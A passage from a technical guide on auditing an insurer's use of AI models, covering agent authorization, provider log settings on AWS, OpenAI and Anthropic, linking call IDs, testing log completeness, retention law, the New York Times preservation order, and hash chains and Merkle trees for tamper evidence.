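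The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk on 10 November that still called the project "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, offers a summary of the responses and continues to invite comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's new term for AI.)

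On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series that began in August, followed on 27 October. The insurer can use this material now, but it can't yet copy a tested design from NIST.

Delegation between companies will probably take longer. The February paper concentrates on companies that control both the agents and the systems they use, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. It doesn't place agents from known business partners in either group. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) had already listed delegated authority among the complex long-term questions.

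Suppose the insurer's agent asks a hospital's agent for the missing kidney test. The hospital has no account for underwriter-0412 and cannot look up grant-7719. It would have to trust the insurer's authorization server to have checked both, and the two organisations would have to agree on what "read" allows.

The insurer and the hospital would also have to agree on who is responsible if the agent asks for too much. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and note that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. For now, they would need to put all of this in a contract. Until they have one, it's safer for the underwriter to request the test result from the hospital directly.

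## Choosing and switching on the logs

Suppose an applicant complains in March that the insurer overcharged her in December because of a heart condition she doesn't have. An investigator has to find one inference call among the roughly ninety million the insurer has made since then. If the relevant log was off that day, nobody can recreate it in March, so the insurer has to work out in advance what the investigator will ask.

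### Six questions about one call

| Question | Where the answer should be | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the model? | Access log | The underwriter's name, because the provider sees only the application |
| Under whose authority? | The application's access log and the stored approval | The number that connects the two |
| Which model version answered? | Access log | The exact version, if the application asked for a general name |
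| What was sent and returned? | Content log | All of it, if nobody switched the log on |
| Which data did the application retrieve? | The document store's access log | The version of each document |
| Who changed the settings? | Administrative log | Anything that happened before someone enabled the log |

Investigating the complaint could require all six answers. The content log shows whether the model invented the heart condition or copied it from a letter. If it came from a letter, the document store's log shows which one. The hospital may have corrected that letter since December, so the log needs to record the document's version as well as its number. The administrative log shows whether anyone switched the application to a different model that week.

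The name in a log may not identify the exact version of the model that handled a call. If Amazon Bedrock's content log names an inference profile, a setting that passes calls on to a model, the investigator also has to know which model the profile was using on the day of the call. On the insurer's own vLLM server, the model's name can stay the same after a training job has replaced the weights, so the insurer should record the version of the weights with every call.

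### Amazon Bedrock's two endpoints

AWS logs Bedrock's two endpoints, `bedrock-runtime` and the newer `bedrock-mantle`, differently. The two can look much the same to a developer because both accept calls in OpenAI's formats.

AWS treats ordinary inference calls on the runtime endpoint as management events, a category mainly for administrative operations. CloudTrail records these events by default at no extra charge, so the insurer gets an access log without switching one on. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, each entry shows who made the request, when and from which IP address. The sample entry also includes the model and a request ID, but no text from the prompt or the answer.

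Several other operations on Bedrock are data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer selects and pays for them. They include calls to Bedrock's agents, checks by its guardrails and searches of its knowledge bases, which are document collections that AWS indexes for the customer. If the insurer moved its document search into a knowledge base, it would have no AWS record of the searches until somebody selected those events.

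On Mantle, inference calls are data events. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail records project creation and the start of training jobs there by default, but not inference calls. To get an access log, an administrator has to add Mantle's resource types to a trail, the setting that delivers CloudTrail's events to storage. The sample command in AWS's guide selects only data events and may replace a trail's earlier selection, so an administrator who runs it on an existing trail should check that the trail still collects management events.

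Mantle's events also carry a different source name, so saved searches and alarms that look for Bedrock's older names will miss them.

The content log is a third, separate setting. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that it is off by default and covers one account in one region. An administrator switches it on like this:

1. Create a place for the records in the same account and region. This can be an S3 storage bucket, a log group in CloudWatch (AWS's service for searching logs), or both.
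2. Give Bedrock permission to write there.
3. Choose which kinds of data to record: text, images, embeddings or video. An insurer that sends scanned letters to a model needs images as well as text.
4. Repeat this in every account and region where anyone can run a model. Four accounts in two regions need eight configurations.

The choice of storage matters for long medical files. A log entry holds up to 100 KB of prompt, or around 16,000 words of English, and the same amount of answer. AWS saves anything larger as a separate file in S3, but only if the customer has supplied an S3 location. An insurer that chose CloudWatch alone might therefore lose the prompts that contain the most medical history.

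AWS's content log does not currently cover Mantle. If a developer changes one line in the underwriting application's settings, from the runtime address to Mantle's, to use a feature available only there, the summaries keep arriving and no error appears. But the content log stops receiving prompts, and the access log stops receiving calls unless someone has selected Mantle's data events. The insurer should block Mantle across its organisation until it has enabled those events and set up its own gateway to keep the text.

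Counting CloudTrail entries can also overstate the number of calls. When the runtime endpoint streams an answer, AWS adds a second event at the end with the number of tokens used. Both events have the same name, identity and IP address, and only the event type distinguishes them: `AwsApiCall` for the call and `AwsServiceEvent` for the completion. A trail that also collects Bedrock's data events records both events twice, so 400,000 streaming calls a day would produce 1.6 million entries a day. For a correct total, the insurer should count only `AwsApiCall` entries in the management category.

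AWS also sells Anthropic's own platform, under the name Claude Platform on AWS. AWS's *Monitoring and logging* also classifies inference calls on this platform as data events, under another resource type. A company that moves to this platform from Bedrock's runtime endpoint will lose the free access log of its Claude use, and will have no access log unless it configures a new one.

### What the developers' own logs leave out

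OpenAI and Anthropic each offer customers an administrative log, and in both cases the customer has to switch it on.

On OpenAI's platform, an organisation owner enables the audit log in the settings and can't disable it afterwards without contacting OpenAI's support staff, which hinders an intruder who has an owner's password. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* says that the log covers changes to users, projects, keys and settings, and that it is separate from the content of API requests and responses. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists the events, including failed logins, new lists of permitted IP addresses and changes to workload identity federation. When someone acts with an admin key, OpenAI records the event under the organisation's default project, so an investigator who searches only the underwriting project may miss it.

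One of the listed events records a change to a setting called API call logging, which makes OpenAI store data from calls for some or all projects. This could serve as a content log, though one developer in the forum thread *How do I enable logging for the OpenAI API?* describes it as a tool for training and evaluating models, not for auditing. It is also a poor fit for a health insurer, because OpenAI ignores requests to store an answer if the insurer has zero data retention.

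OpenAI keeps its own logs to detect abuse and enforce its policies. These logs may contain prompts and answers, but OpenAI normally deletes them within 30 days, so they would be gone by the time the applicant complained in March. The insurer shouldn't rely on them for an investigation.

Anthropic's administrative log, the Activity Feed, has a much longer list of events. *Query compliance activities* names more than 640 types, from new API keys to comments on shared documents, but none includes the text of an API call. An administrator of a standalone organisation can switch the feed off. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the feed records who switched it off and when, but nobody can recover the other events that happened while it was off.

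A developer's log doesn't show use of its model through a cloud company either. If the insurer calls Claude through Bedrock, the record of the call belongs in the insurer's AWS account. Anthropic can give companies on its Enterprise plan transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, but *Design your compliance integration* says the transcripts leave out sessions that run through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and those that use an ordinary API key. An insurer whose programmers use Claude Code through Bedrock could search Anthropic's transcripts, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that nobody was using it.

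Anthropic can also give a customer a record of when Anthropic employees have read the customer's prompts, but the customer has to request it (*Access Transparency*). An entry gives the time, the team and a reason, such as a safety review, but not the employee's name. It identifies the text only by a message ID, so the insurer can't tell whose medical file the employee saw unless the insurer's application stored that ID at the time of the call. The record covers the direct API and Claude Platform on AWS, but not Bedrock.

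Chat products need their own logs. An underwriter who pastes a medical file into ChatGPT won't appear in the API logs. OpenAI offers Enterprise customers a Compliance Logs Platform. OpenAI says the data is available after a delay of minutes and kept for only 30 days, so a customer who needs it for longer has to keep downloading it.

The table compares the routes for API calls. "Not in these logs" refers only to the logs in the same row, and the insurer can often record the missing information itself.

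| Route | On by default | Must be switched on | Not in these logs | Delay | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, runtime endpoint | Ordinary calls without their text; changes to settings | Prompts and answers; agent, retrieval and guardrail events | The underwriter, unless the application adds an identifier | Not stated | Recent events in CloudTrail; longer in the customer's own storage |
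| Bedrock, Mantle endpoint | Changes to projects and training jobs | Calls without their text, for a charge | Prompts and answers | Not stated | As above |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Changes to workspaces | Calls, for a charge | Anthropic employees' views, which appear in Anthropic's feed | Not stated | As above |
| OpenAI's API | No administrative log; one interface, the Responses API, stores its answers | Administrative log; storage of other calls | Prompts and answers, in the administrative log | Not stated | Administrative log: no fixed period; stored answers: at least 30 days |
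| Anthropic's API | Nothing in the Activity Feed | Activity Feed; record of employees' views | Inference calls and their text | One minute; up to two business days for employees' views | Six years |

"Not stated" means the company's guide to the log gives no figure for the delay, so the insurer has to measure it. OpenAI keeps its administrative log on a "best-effort basis" and advises customers to export copies. The law determines how long the insurer must keep its copies. The insurer will also need to redact its content log.

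Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, which the insurer doesn't use, have long split their logs in a similar way. Google Cloud records administrative changes automatically, but customers have to switch on logging of who accessed data for most services. Azure also records changes to a customer's resources automatically, but the customer has to create a "diagnostic setting" to collect a service's own request logs. On both platforms, a log of calls doesn't necessarily include the prompts. These defaults can change, so a company using either platform should check the current documentation for its model service.

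The documentation can be confusing too. Google also sells its Gemini models through a separate developer API. One version of Google's *Logs and datasets* states that this API's main interface doesn't store requests by default, while another states that it does. Google presumably changed the default at some point, and a developer who had read only one version could easily be wrong about whether Google was storing medical text.

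### One record that connects four systems

The insurer has to write its own access log for the direct routes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its gateway can write the log for all three routes, but the application has to supply the underwriter's name and the list of documents it found.

Suppose the agent that read file A-20417 for underwriter-0412 now sends its summary request through Claude Platform on AWS, which returns two request IDs. The complete record could look like this:

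```json
{
  "call_id": "call-9d41c7e2",
  "attempt": 1,
  "time": "2026-12-07T09:03:14Z",
  "user": "underwriter-0412",
  "agent": "file-summary-agent",
  "permission": "grant-7719",
  "application": {
    "service_account": "underwriting-prod",
    "version": "5.8.2",
    "instructions": "heart-summary-12"
  },
  "retrieved": [
    { "file": "A-20417", "document": "letter-03", "version": 2 },
    { "file": "A-20417", "document": "ecg-01", "version": 1 }
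  ],
  "gateway": {
    "request_id": "gw-58120",
    "service_account": "gateway-prod"
  },
  "cloud": {
    "name": "aws",
    "request_id": "aws-request-EXAMPLE"
  },
  "provider": {
    "name": "anthropic",
    "request_id": "req_EXAMPLE",
    "message_id": "msg_EXAMPLE"
  },
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "input_tokens": 6120,
  "output_tokens": 410,
  "status": 200,
  "answer_complete": true,
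  "content_record": "content-9d41c7e2"
}
```

The record contains no medical text. Its last field points to an entry in the content log. The insurer stores that log separately so that an employee can investigate who called the model without reading anyone's diagnosis. File numbers are still sensitive because they show that the insurer examined a particular person's heart records.

The call ID connects the systems in four steps:

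1. The application creates the ID before it searches for documents, so that even a call that fails early leaves a trace.
2. It sends the ID to the document store with the search and to the gateway with the prompt. Both write it in their own logs. The approval number alone isn't enough, because grant-7719 may cover several calls during its ten minutes.
3. The gateway passes the ID on to the model service, if the service has a field for it.
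4. When the answer arrives, the gateway copies the service's own request IDs and the message ID into the record.

An investigator can then use the applicant's file number to find the call and its AWS request ID, and use that ID to find the CloudTrail entry, provided that someone enabled data events. The investigator can also trace a suspicious CloudTrail entry back to the underwriter.

The third step works differently on each service. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes a header, `X-Client-Request-Id`, for an identifier of up to 512 characters. OpenAI logs the identifier on its main endpoints, and its support staff can use it to check whether a request arrived, even if the connection failed before a response came back. Bedrock's runtime endpoint accepts labels called request metadata and writes them in the content log. Mantle copies similar labels into CloudTrail for calls in OpenAI's two main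 formats. AWS doesn't list them among the fields it records for calls in Anthropic's format, so those calls have to be matched by AWS's own request ID.

The call ID should be random because AWS copies Mantle's labels into CloudTrail word for word. An application that used applicants' names as labels would put those names in a log that many administrators can read. The insurer could use Traceparent between its own systems. http.dev lists this web standard as an alternative to custom request IDs.

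Anthropic's software library repeats a request up to twice after a temporary failure, so one question from an underwriter can produce three requests with three different request IDs. If the application and the gateway each retry twice, the total can reach nine. The record therefore includes an attempt number, and the gateway should write a record for every attempt it can detect. For OpenAI, the gateway should add the attempt number to the call ID, because OpenAI asks for a different value in each request.

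Without a common ID, the investigator would have to match the logs by time. At twelve calls a second, any ten-second window contains about 120 candidate calls, and the clocks on two servers may differ by a second or more.

### What a shared key hides

Suppose the underwriting application and a monthly report use the same API key, and their traffic leaves the insurer's network through the same IP address. An intruder on one of the insurer's servers has found the key too. The provider's record of three calls might look like this:

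| Time | Credential and address in the provider's record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 09:03:14 | key-07, 203.0.113.8 | The application summarised file A-20417 |
| 09:03:15 | key-07, 203.0.113.8 | An employee restarted the monthly report |
| 09:03:15 | key-07, 203.0.113.8 | The intruder ran a model for a reseller's customer |

The second column is accurate but almost useless, because it proves only that someone with the key made each call, and any of the three could have done so. The insurer can't revoke the key to stop the intruder without also stopping the medical summaries.

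Usage reports don't help much either. OpenAI can group its figures by API key, but when programs share one key, there is only one total. If that total rises from 40,000 calls a day to 64,000, the insurer can see the increase but has to ask the owner of every program that has the key what caused it.

Labels can't replace separate credentials, because the caller writes the labels. In Bedrock's content log, AWS fills in every field except the request metadata. An intruder with the shared key could label each call "underwriting", and the false label would look just like a true one. The identity field is much better evidence, since AWS takes it from the credential. It includes the role and session names, so applications with separate roles are easy to tell apart.

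An AI gateway causes a milder form of the same problem. If twenty applications call Bedrock through one gateway, AWS records the gateway's identity for all of them. The insurer then depends on the gateway's log to tell them apart, and that log will be wrong if an employee borrows an application's virtual key for a quick test.

The gateway must also record calls even when the caller doesn't want it to. Cloudflare's AI Gateway logs requests by default, but a header can override that setting for a single request. This may suit a developer sending something private, but a compromised application could also use it to hide its calls. An insurer with a gateway like this should therefore remove such headers from incoming requests.

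### Testing every route

A log can be enabled and still not receive entries. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large internal service into several smaller ones and failed to set a variable that one of them needed to publish audit events. That service silently dropped events of 18 types, including the creation of keys and the removal of users. A separate fault had disrupted OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. OpenAI later explained that it found the problem only when customers reported it on 19 February 2026.

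The fault affected customers who had switched the log on correctly. Engineers fixed it in less than two and a half hours, but the rebuilt entries show changes, such as a key created in January, without showing who made them or from which IP address, because OpenAI hadn't stored those details anywhere else.

The insurer can look for such gaps by making calls of its own and checking that they appear in the logs:

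1. **List the routes.** Each combination of provider, account, region and endpoint counts separately. The list should include routes that are supposed to be closed, such as Mantle.
2. **Send four calls on each route.** One is ordinary, one streams its answer, one is larger than 100 KB, and one uses a credential without permission. Each has its own call ID and a unique phrase in an invented medical note, so that the test adds no real patient to the logs.
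3. **Make an administrative change.** Inviting a test address to the organisation and then withdrawing the invitation is harmless, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interface for managing invitations. On AWS, the test can create and archive an empty Mantle project.
4. **Search the logs.** The test looks for the call IDs, the phrases and the administrative change, and notes how long each took to appear. This gives the insurer a delay for the services that don't state one.
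5. **Compare the details.** The identity, model, token counts and text must match what the test sent. An entry with the wrong identity or half of the prompt counts as a failure.
6. **Count.** The test sends a hundred calls in a row and checks that it finds a hundred, after leaving out AWS's completion events and copies.

The insurer needs to write down the expected results first. For the routes in this example, they would be:

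| Route | Record of the call | Text of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, runtime endpoint | A management event in CloudTrail and an entry at the gateway | AWS's content log, with the large prompt as a separate file in S3 |
| Bedrock, Mantle endpoint | A refusal while the route is closed; later, a `CreateInference` data event and an entry at the gateway | The gateway's content log |
| Anthropic's API | An entry at the gateway | The gateway's content log |
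| vLLM server | Entries at the reverse proxy and the gateway | The gateway's content log |

The call without permission should fail on every route and leave an entry in the log of whichever system refused it. If the gateway refuses it, the model service will have no record of it. The insurer should therefore also send a call without permission directly to each service, from a test machine that is allowed to connect.

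The insurer should run the whole test after any change to an account, a gateway or a log setting. A shorter version without the hundred calls can run every hour. With four calls on each of six routes, it makes 576 calls a day, less than 0.1% of the insurer's traffic. A daily invitation to a test address would probably have revealed OpenAI's missing events within a day, since invitations were among the 18 types.

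The test can't cover a route that nobody has listed, such as an old project with a forgotten key. To find such routes, the insurer can compare its own records with the provider's usage figures, which come from a separate system. OpenAI reports usage by the minute, hour or day, and customers can filter the figures by key, user or model. Retries and different time zones may explain a small difference. But if OpenAI counts 52,000 requests from a key in a day and the gateway recorded only 50,000, some program may be using the key without going through the gateway.

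## How long to keep prompt logs and how to protect the people in them

To settle the complaint about the heart condition, the insurer's investigator needs to read the exact prompt and answer from December. But nobody will ever dispute most of the calls in the content log, and each may hold part of someone's medical history. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to hold no more personal data than it needs for its purpose, and to keep it no longer than necessary. The log is also attractive to thieves because it holds the most relevant passages from the medical files, each with a summary, so an intruder doesn't have to search through whole files in the document store.

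### What the legal periods cover

| Rule | Period | What it names | What some people read into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | At least six months | Logs that a high-risk AI system generates automatically | That these logs must include full prompts |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Six years | Policies, procedures and written records of required actions | That access logs are such records |
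| PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard | 12 months | Audit logs | That prompts belong in an audit log |

The AI Act classes health insurance pricing as a high-risk use of AI. Deployers, the companies that use such systems, must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months once the duty applies, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, sets the same minimum for providers, which develop the systems. An insurer may be both, because a company that uses a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the insurer buys the application from a vendor instead, the two must each keep their own part of the logs, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act*. The 2026 amendment kept the six-month minimum, according to the consolidated text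 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

Deleting the logs after 180 days would break the rule, since six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. The insurer may also have to keep them longer. It is probably a financial institution with governance duties under EU financial services law, and such institutions must keep these logs with the documentation that law requires.

It is less clear whether "logs" includes the text of prompts. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record "events" automatically, and an access log records each call as an event. But if the underwriting application also writes a content log automatically, a regulator could reasonably treat that as one of the system's logs too. Data protection law can override the six-month minimum, but the GDPR doesn't give a number of days. Unless its lawyers are confident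 that "logs" excludes prompt text, the insurer should keep the text for the full six months.

HIPAA's six-year retention requirement, often quoted as a rule about logs, applies to documentation. According to d3rx's *HIPAA Security Rule Documentation Standard (45 CFR 164.316)*, this consists of policies, procedures and written records of the actions, activities or assessments that the Security Rule requires. Under the wording in FindLaw's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*, a company must keep it for six years from its creation or from the date it was last in effect, whichever is later. A policy that the insurer adopts in 2027 and replaces in 2030 must therefore stay on file until 2036.

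Vendors such as HIPAA Certify (*HIPAA Log Retention Requirements*) read this together with a separate duty to record and examine activity in systems that hold health data, and conclude that access logs must also be kept for six years. That goes further than the wording, which clearly covers a report on a log review but doesn't mention the log itself. Keeping access logs for six years is still a sensible precaution because they contain no medical text, but the argument for keeping full prompts that long is much weaker.

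The card standard requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis, as quoted in WithPCI's *10.5.1 Retain audit log history for at least 12 months*. This applies to the insurer only for systems that handle card data, and the underwriting application shouldn't. If an applicant's letter includes a card number, though, the number ends up in the content log. TrustedSec's *PCI DSS Payment Card Data Retention* explains that the standard also requires a company to delete stored card data at the end of a set period and check at least every three months that it has done so. The easiest solution is to remove card numbers before the application builds the prompt.

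### What the providers keep

OpenAI also keeps a copy of the insurer's text in its API logs, normally for up to 30 days. It keeps prompts and answers for longer if the law requires it, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Some features also store content between calls, for a period that depends on the endpoint and the customer's settings.

With a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI neither logs the text nor stores it between calls. The agreement covers only calls through zero-retention endpoints, so a developer who switches to another endpoint may lose this protection without noticing. On Bedrock, the organisation-wide rule requiring zero retention helps prevent similar mistakes.

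Terms like these change often, and two agreements called "zero retention" may differ. Before sending medical files, the insurer should ask each provider which endpoints and features the agreement covers, whether the provider keeps text that its abuse filters flag, and who can read it. The agreement doesn't affect the insurer's own gateway and content log, which become more important because the provider will have no copy of a disputed prompt.

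### How a court overrode OpenAI's deletion promise

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all of its logs, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

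On 13 May, Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required it.

The order covered API customers as well as most versions of ChatGPT. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, or API calls under zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had stored no data from those calls to preserve. If the insurer had sent medical summaries through an ordinary API account that June, OpenAI would have had to keep all of them, including those about European applicants, past the 30 days.

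The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve output on 26 September, after four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the output of accounts linked to about 90 website domains, wherever the requests came from. OpenAI said it had stored the saved data securely and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

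The news organisations also wanted to read some of the logs. On 5 January 2026 the district court upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The court reasoned partly that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. That argument would be weaker for the insurer's applicants, who never chose to put their medical files into a prompt. In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

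The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting logs, including some the parties had already selected as evidence. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI formally opposed the motion in August and accused the news organisations of trying to "rewrite history".

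Whoever is right, a court can override a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days. Zero retention protected customers better in this case, although a future court could conceivably order a provider to start recording.

The insurer could receive a similar order about its own logs. Under US law, a company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records (a litigation hold). OpenAI had told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the chats that referred to the plaintiffs' articles, a statement the plaintiffs now call false, and the order that followed covered all chats. A company that can easily preserve one applicant's records has a better argument against an order to keep everyone's.

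### Six ways to keep the text, and what each costs an investigator

| What the insurer keeps | What an investigator can do | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read any call | Nothing |
| Redacted text | Follow the general course of a call | Whatever the filter removed, including by mistake |
| Hashes | Check whether a copy from elsewhere is genuine | The text itself |
| A 1% sample | Estimate how often common faults occur | 99 out of 100 disputed calls |
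| Text encrypted with one key per applicant | Read a call until the insurer deletes the key | Quick searches across applicants, and later all of one person's text |
| Full text for a short period, then only access logs | Read recent calls and trace older ones | The wording of older calls |

Redaction can remove too much as well as too little. OpenAI ran an AI tool on the 20 million logs, and it made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per log. OpenAI called the redactions "intentionally robust", but Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before fact-finding ended. The News Plaintiffs say this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which they needed to search for.

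The insurer's equivalent would be a filter that removed diagnoses and dates. An investigator could then see that the model had summarised a letter, but not whether the letter mentioned a heart condition. A filter that removed only names and addresses would keep the details the investigator needs, but a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify the patient.

**A hash** is a short string calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the text from the hash. If the applicant produces a printout of her summary, the insurer can hash it and compare the result with its record. The comparison fails if even one space has changed. A thief can easily recover a short value such as a birth date by hashing every possible date and looking for a match, so the insurer should include a secret key in the calculation.

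Hashing the identifiers in a log can make the log harder to search. The plaintiffs complained that OpenAI had hashed its conversation IDs with this result, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. If the insurer replaces its call IDs, it should keep a protected list that links the new IDs to the old ones.

**Sampling** works better for quality control than for investigating complaints. A fault that affects one call in a thousand occurs a thousand times a day at the insurer, and a 1% sample will catch about ten of those cases. But the sample has only a 1% chance of including the one call from December that a complaint is about.

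The sample also has to be random and remain so. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the 20 million logs, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a processing error. They argue that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved material from the web. The insurer can avoid such disputes by deciding at the time of each call whether to include it in the sample, and immediately copying the sampled calls to storage that the deletion program doesn't delete from.

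**Separate keys** let the insurer erase one person's text without finding every copy of it:

1. When an application arrives, the insurer creates an encryption key for that applicant and stores it apart from the log.
2. The gateway encrypts each prompt and answer about the applicant with this key before writing them to the log.
3. An investigator with approval gets temporary use of the key.
4. At the end of the retention period, the insurer deletes the key and every backup of it. The text becomes unreadable everywhere, including on old backup tapes.

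Separate keys also make a litigation hold simple, since the insurer can keep one applicant's key and delete the others on schedule. But an investigator who wants to know how many letters contained the same hidden instruction would have to decrypt thousands of people's letters. Text encrypted with one person's key can also describe someone else. If an applicant's file describes her mother's stroke, and her mother is also a customer, deleting the mother's key leaves that passage readable. Deleting a key also doesn't stop someone who copied it earlier from using the copy.

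### How much the insurer would store

A million calls a day at 8 kilobytes each produce 8 gigabytes of logs a day. That adds up to 1.44 terabytes over 180 days and about 17.5 terabytes over six years, which would fit on one large hard drive.

Eight kilobytes holds only about 1,300 words, including both the prompt and the answer. The heart summary in the earlier example used 6,530 tokens, or roughly 26 kilobytes of text. If every call were that long, six years of text would take up about 57 terabytes, and scanned letters would add much more. Even at that size, the reason to delete text is the risk of theft rather than the cost of storage, because a single theft could expose the contents of 2.2 billion calls.

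Combining the last two choices in the table would probably suit the insurer best. It could keep the full text for 190 days, encrypted with a separate key for each applicant, and the access log for six years. If its lawyers find that financial services law requires keeping the text longer, it can extend the 190 days. The text would take up 1.52 terabytes, and the access log, at about a kilobyte per entry, another 2.2 terabytes. At any time, a thief could reach the text of at most 190 million calls, less than a tenth of the calls made over six years.

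The complaint about December arrives in March, well within the 190 days. If it arrived two years later, the investigator could still use the access log to find which versions of the instructions and documents went into the prompt, and rebuild most of the prompt from the document store. Recovering the answer is harder, because the model may answer the same prompt differently, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then. If a summary influenced a price, the insurer should therefore save it in the applicant's file with the other papers behind the decision.

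Deletion also has to cover copies outside the main log, such as the separate files that AWS creates for large prompts. A developer with temporary access may have copied a faulty summary into a test folder. Separate keys don't protect copies made after decryption, so the insurer has to give such copies their own expiry date.

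## Showing that logs are complete and unaltered

Suppose the investigator finds the December call, and the content log shows that the model copied the heart condition from a hospital letter. The applicant may then ask how she can be sure that nobody changed the log after she complained. The insurer wrote the log, stores it and would benefit from an edit in its favor.

To answer her, the insurer has to support four separate claims.

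| Claim | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed an entry | A hash chain or Merkle tree, if an outsider holds a copy of a later hash; write-once storage | Someone changes the entry before it gets that protection |
| Nobody removed an entry | An outsider's copy of a later hash; write-once storage | Someone removes the newest entries, which no outside copy covers yet |
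| The software left nothing out when it wrote the log | A second writer, meaning a party outside the system that keeps its own account of the same events | A call avoids both records |
| What the software wrote is true | A second writer, for what the model received and returned; the original documents, for the medical facts | Both records repeat the same error |

Vendors who promise "tamper-proof" logs usually offer techniques for the top two rows. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) advises buyers to ask these vendors which record the agent does not write itself.

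### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the software stores a hash with each entry, calculated from the entry and the previous hash. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for one such log, slightly simplified here:

h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ e(i) )

Here e(i) is the text of entry i, the two bars stand for joining the two pieces, and SHA-256 is a standard function that produces a 32-byte hash. The software has to put every entry into a fixed format before hashing it, so that a stray space doesn't cause a false alarm.

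The log below has three entries. The hashes are invented and only four characters long.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:03, underwriter-0412, file A-20417, allowed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:05, underwriter-0412, file A-20988, refused | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 09:11, underwriter-0533, file A-21102, allowed | b40a | e93d |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the refused request and changes the file number in entry 2 to A-20417. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 now gets a different value, say 51f8, which doesn't match the recorded b40a. If the employee also replaces b40a with 51f8, the recorded hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because it depends on b40a. The employee therefore has to recalculate the hashes of entry 3 and every later entry.

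Someone who controls the program that writes the log can easily change an entry and recalculate the hashes. A laptop can do this for a million short entries in seconds, and the rebuilt chain passes every check. An auditor can detect the change only with an old hash that that person couldn't alter. For example, if the auditor wrote down entry 3's hash, e93d, at 09:12, the rebuilt chain will have a different hash at that entry.

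A hash chain is weakest at its last entry, because no later entry depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) changed and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Their hash chain revealed the damage at nine positions but not at the last entry.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove to an outsider that a single entry is unaltered. To connect the December call to a hash that the applicant's lawyer holds, the insurer might have to hand over thousands of later entries about other people.

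A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, A to D, the insurer can prove that C belongs to the log by supplying two hashes: the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The lawyer hashes C, joins the result with the hash of D and hashes the pair. The lawyer then joins that hash with the combined hash of A and B and hashes the pair, which should give the root.

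Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. One tree of that size could hold all of the insurer's million daily calls. The lawyer would see only hashes for the other applicants, and the random call ID in each entry makes it impractical to guess an entry from its hash.

The proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree with this root, but not that the tree contains every call. Someone who controls the log writer can also build a new tree with a new root, so the root needs an outside copy, as the chain does.

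### Protecting old entries from whoever controls the writer

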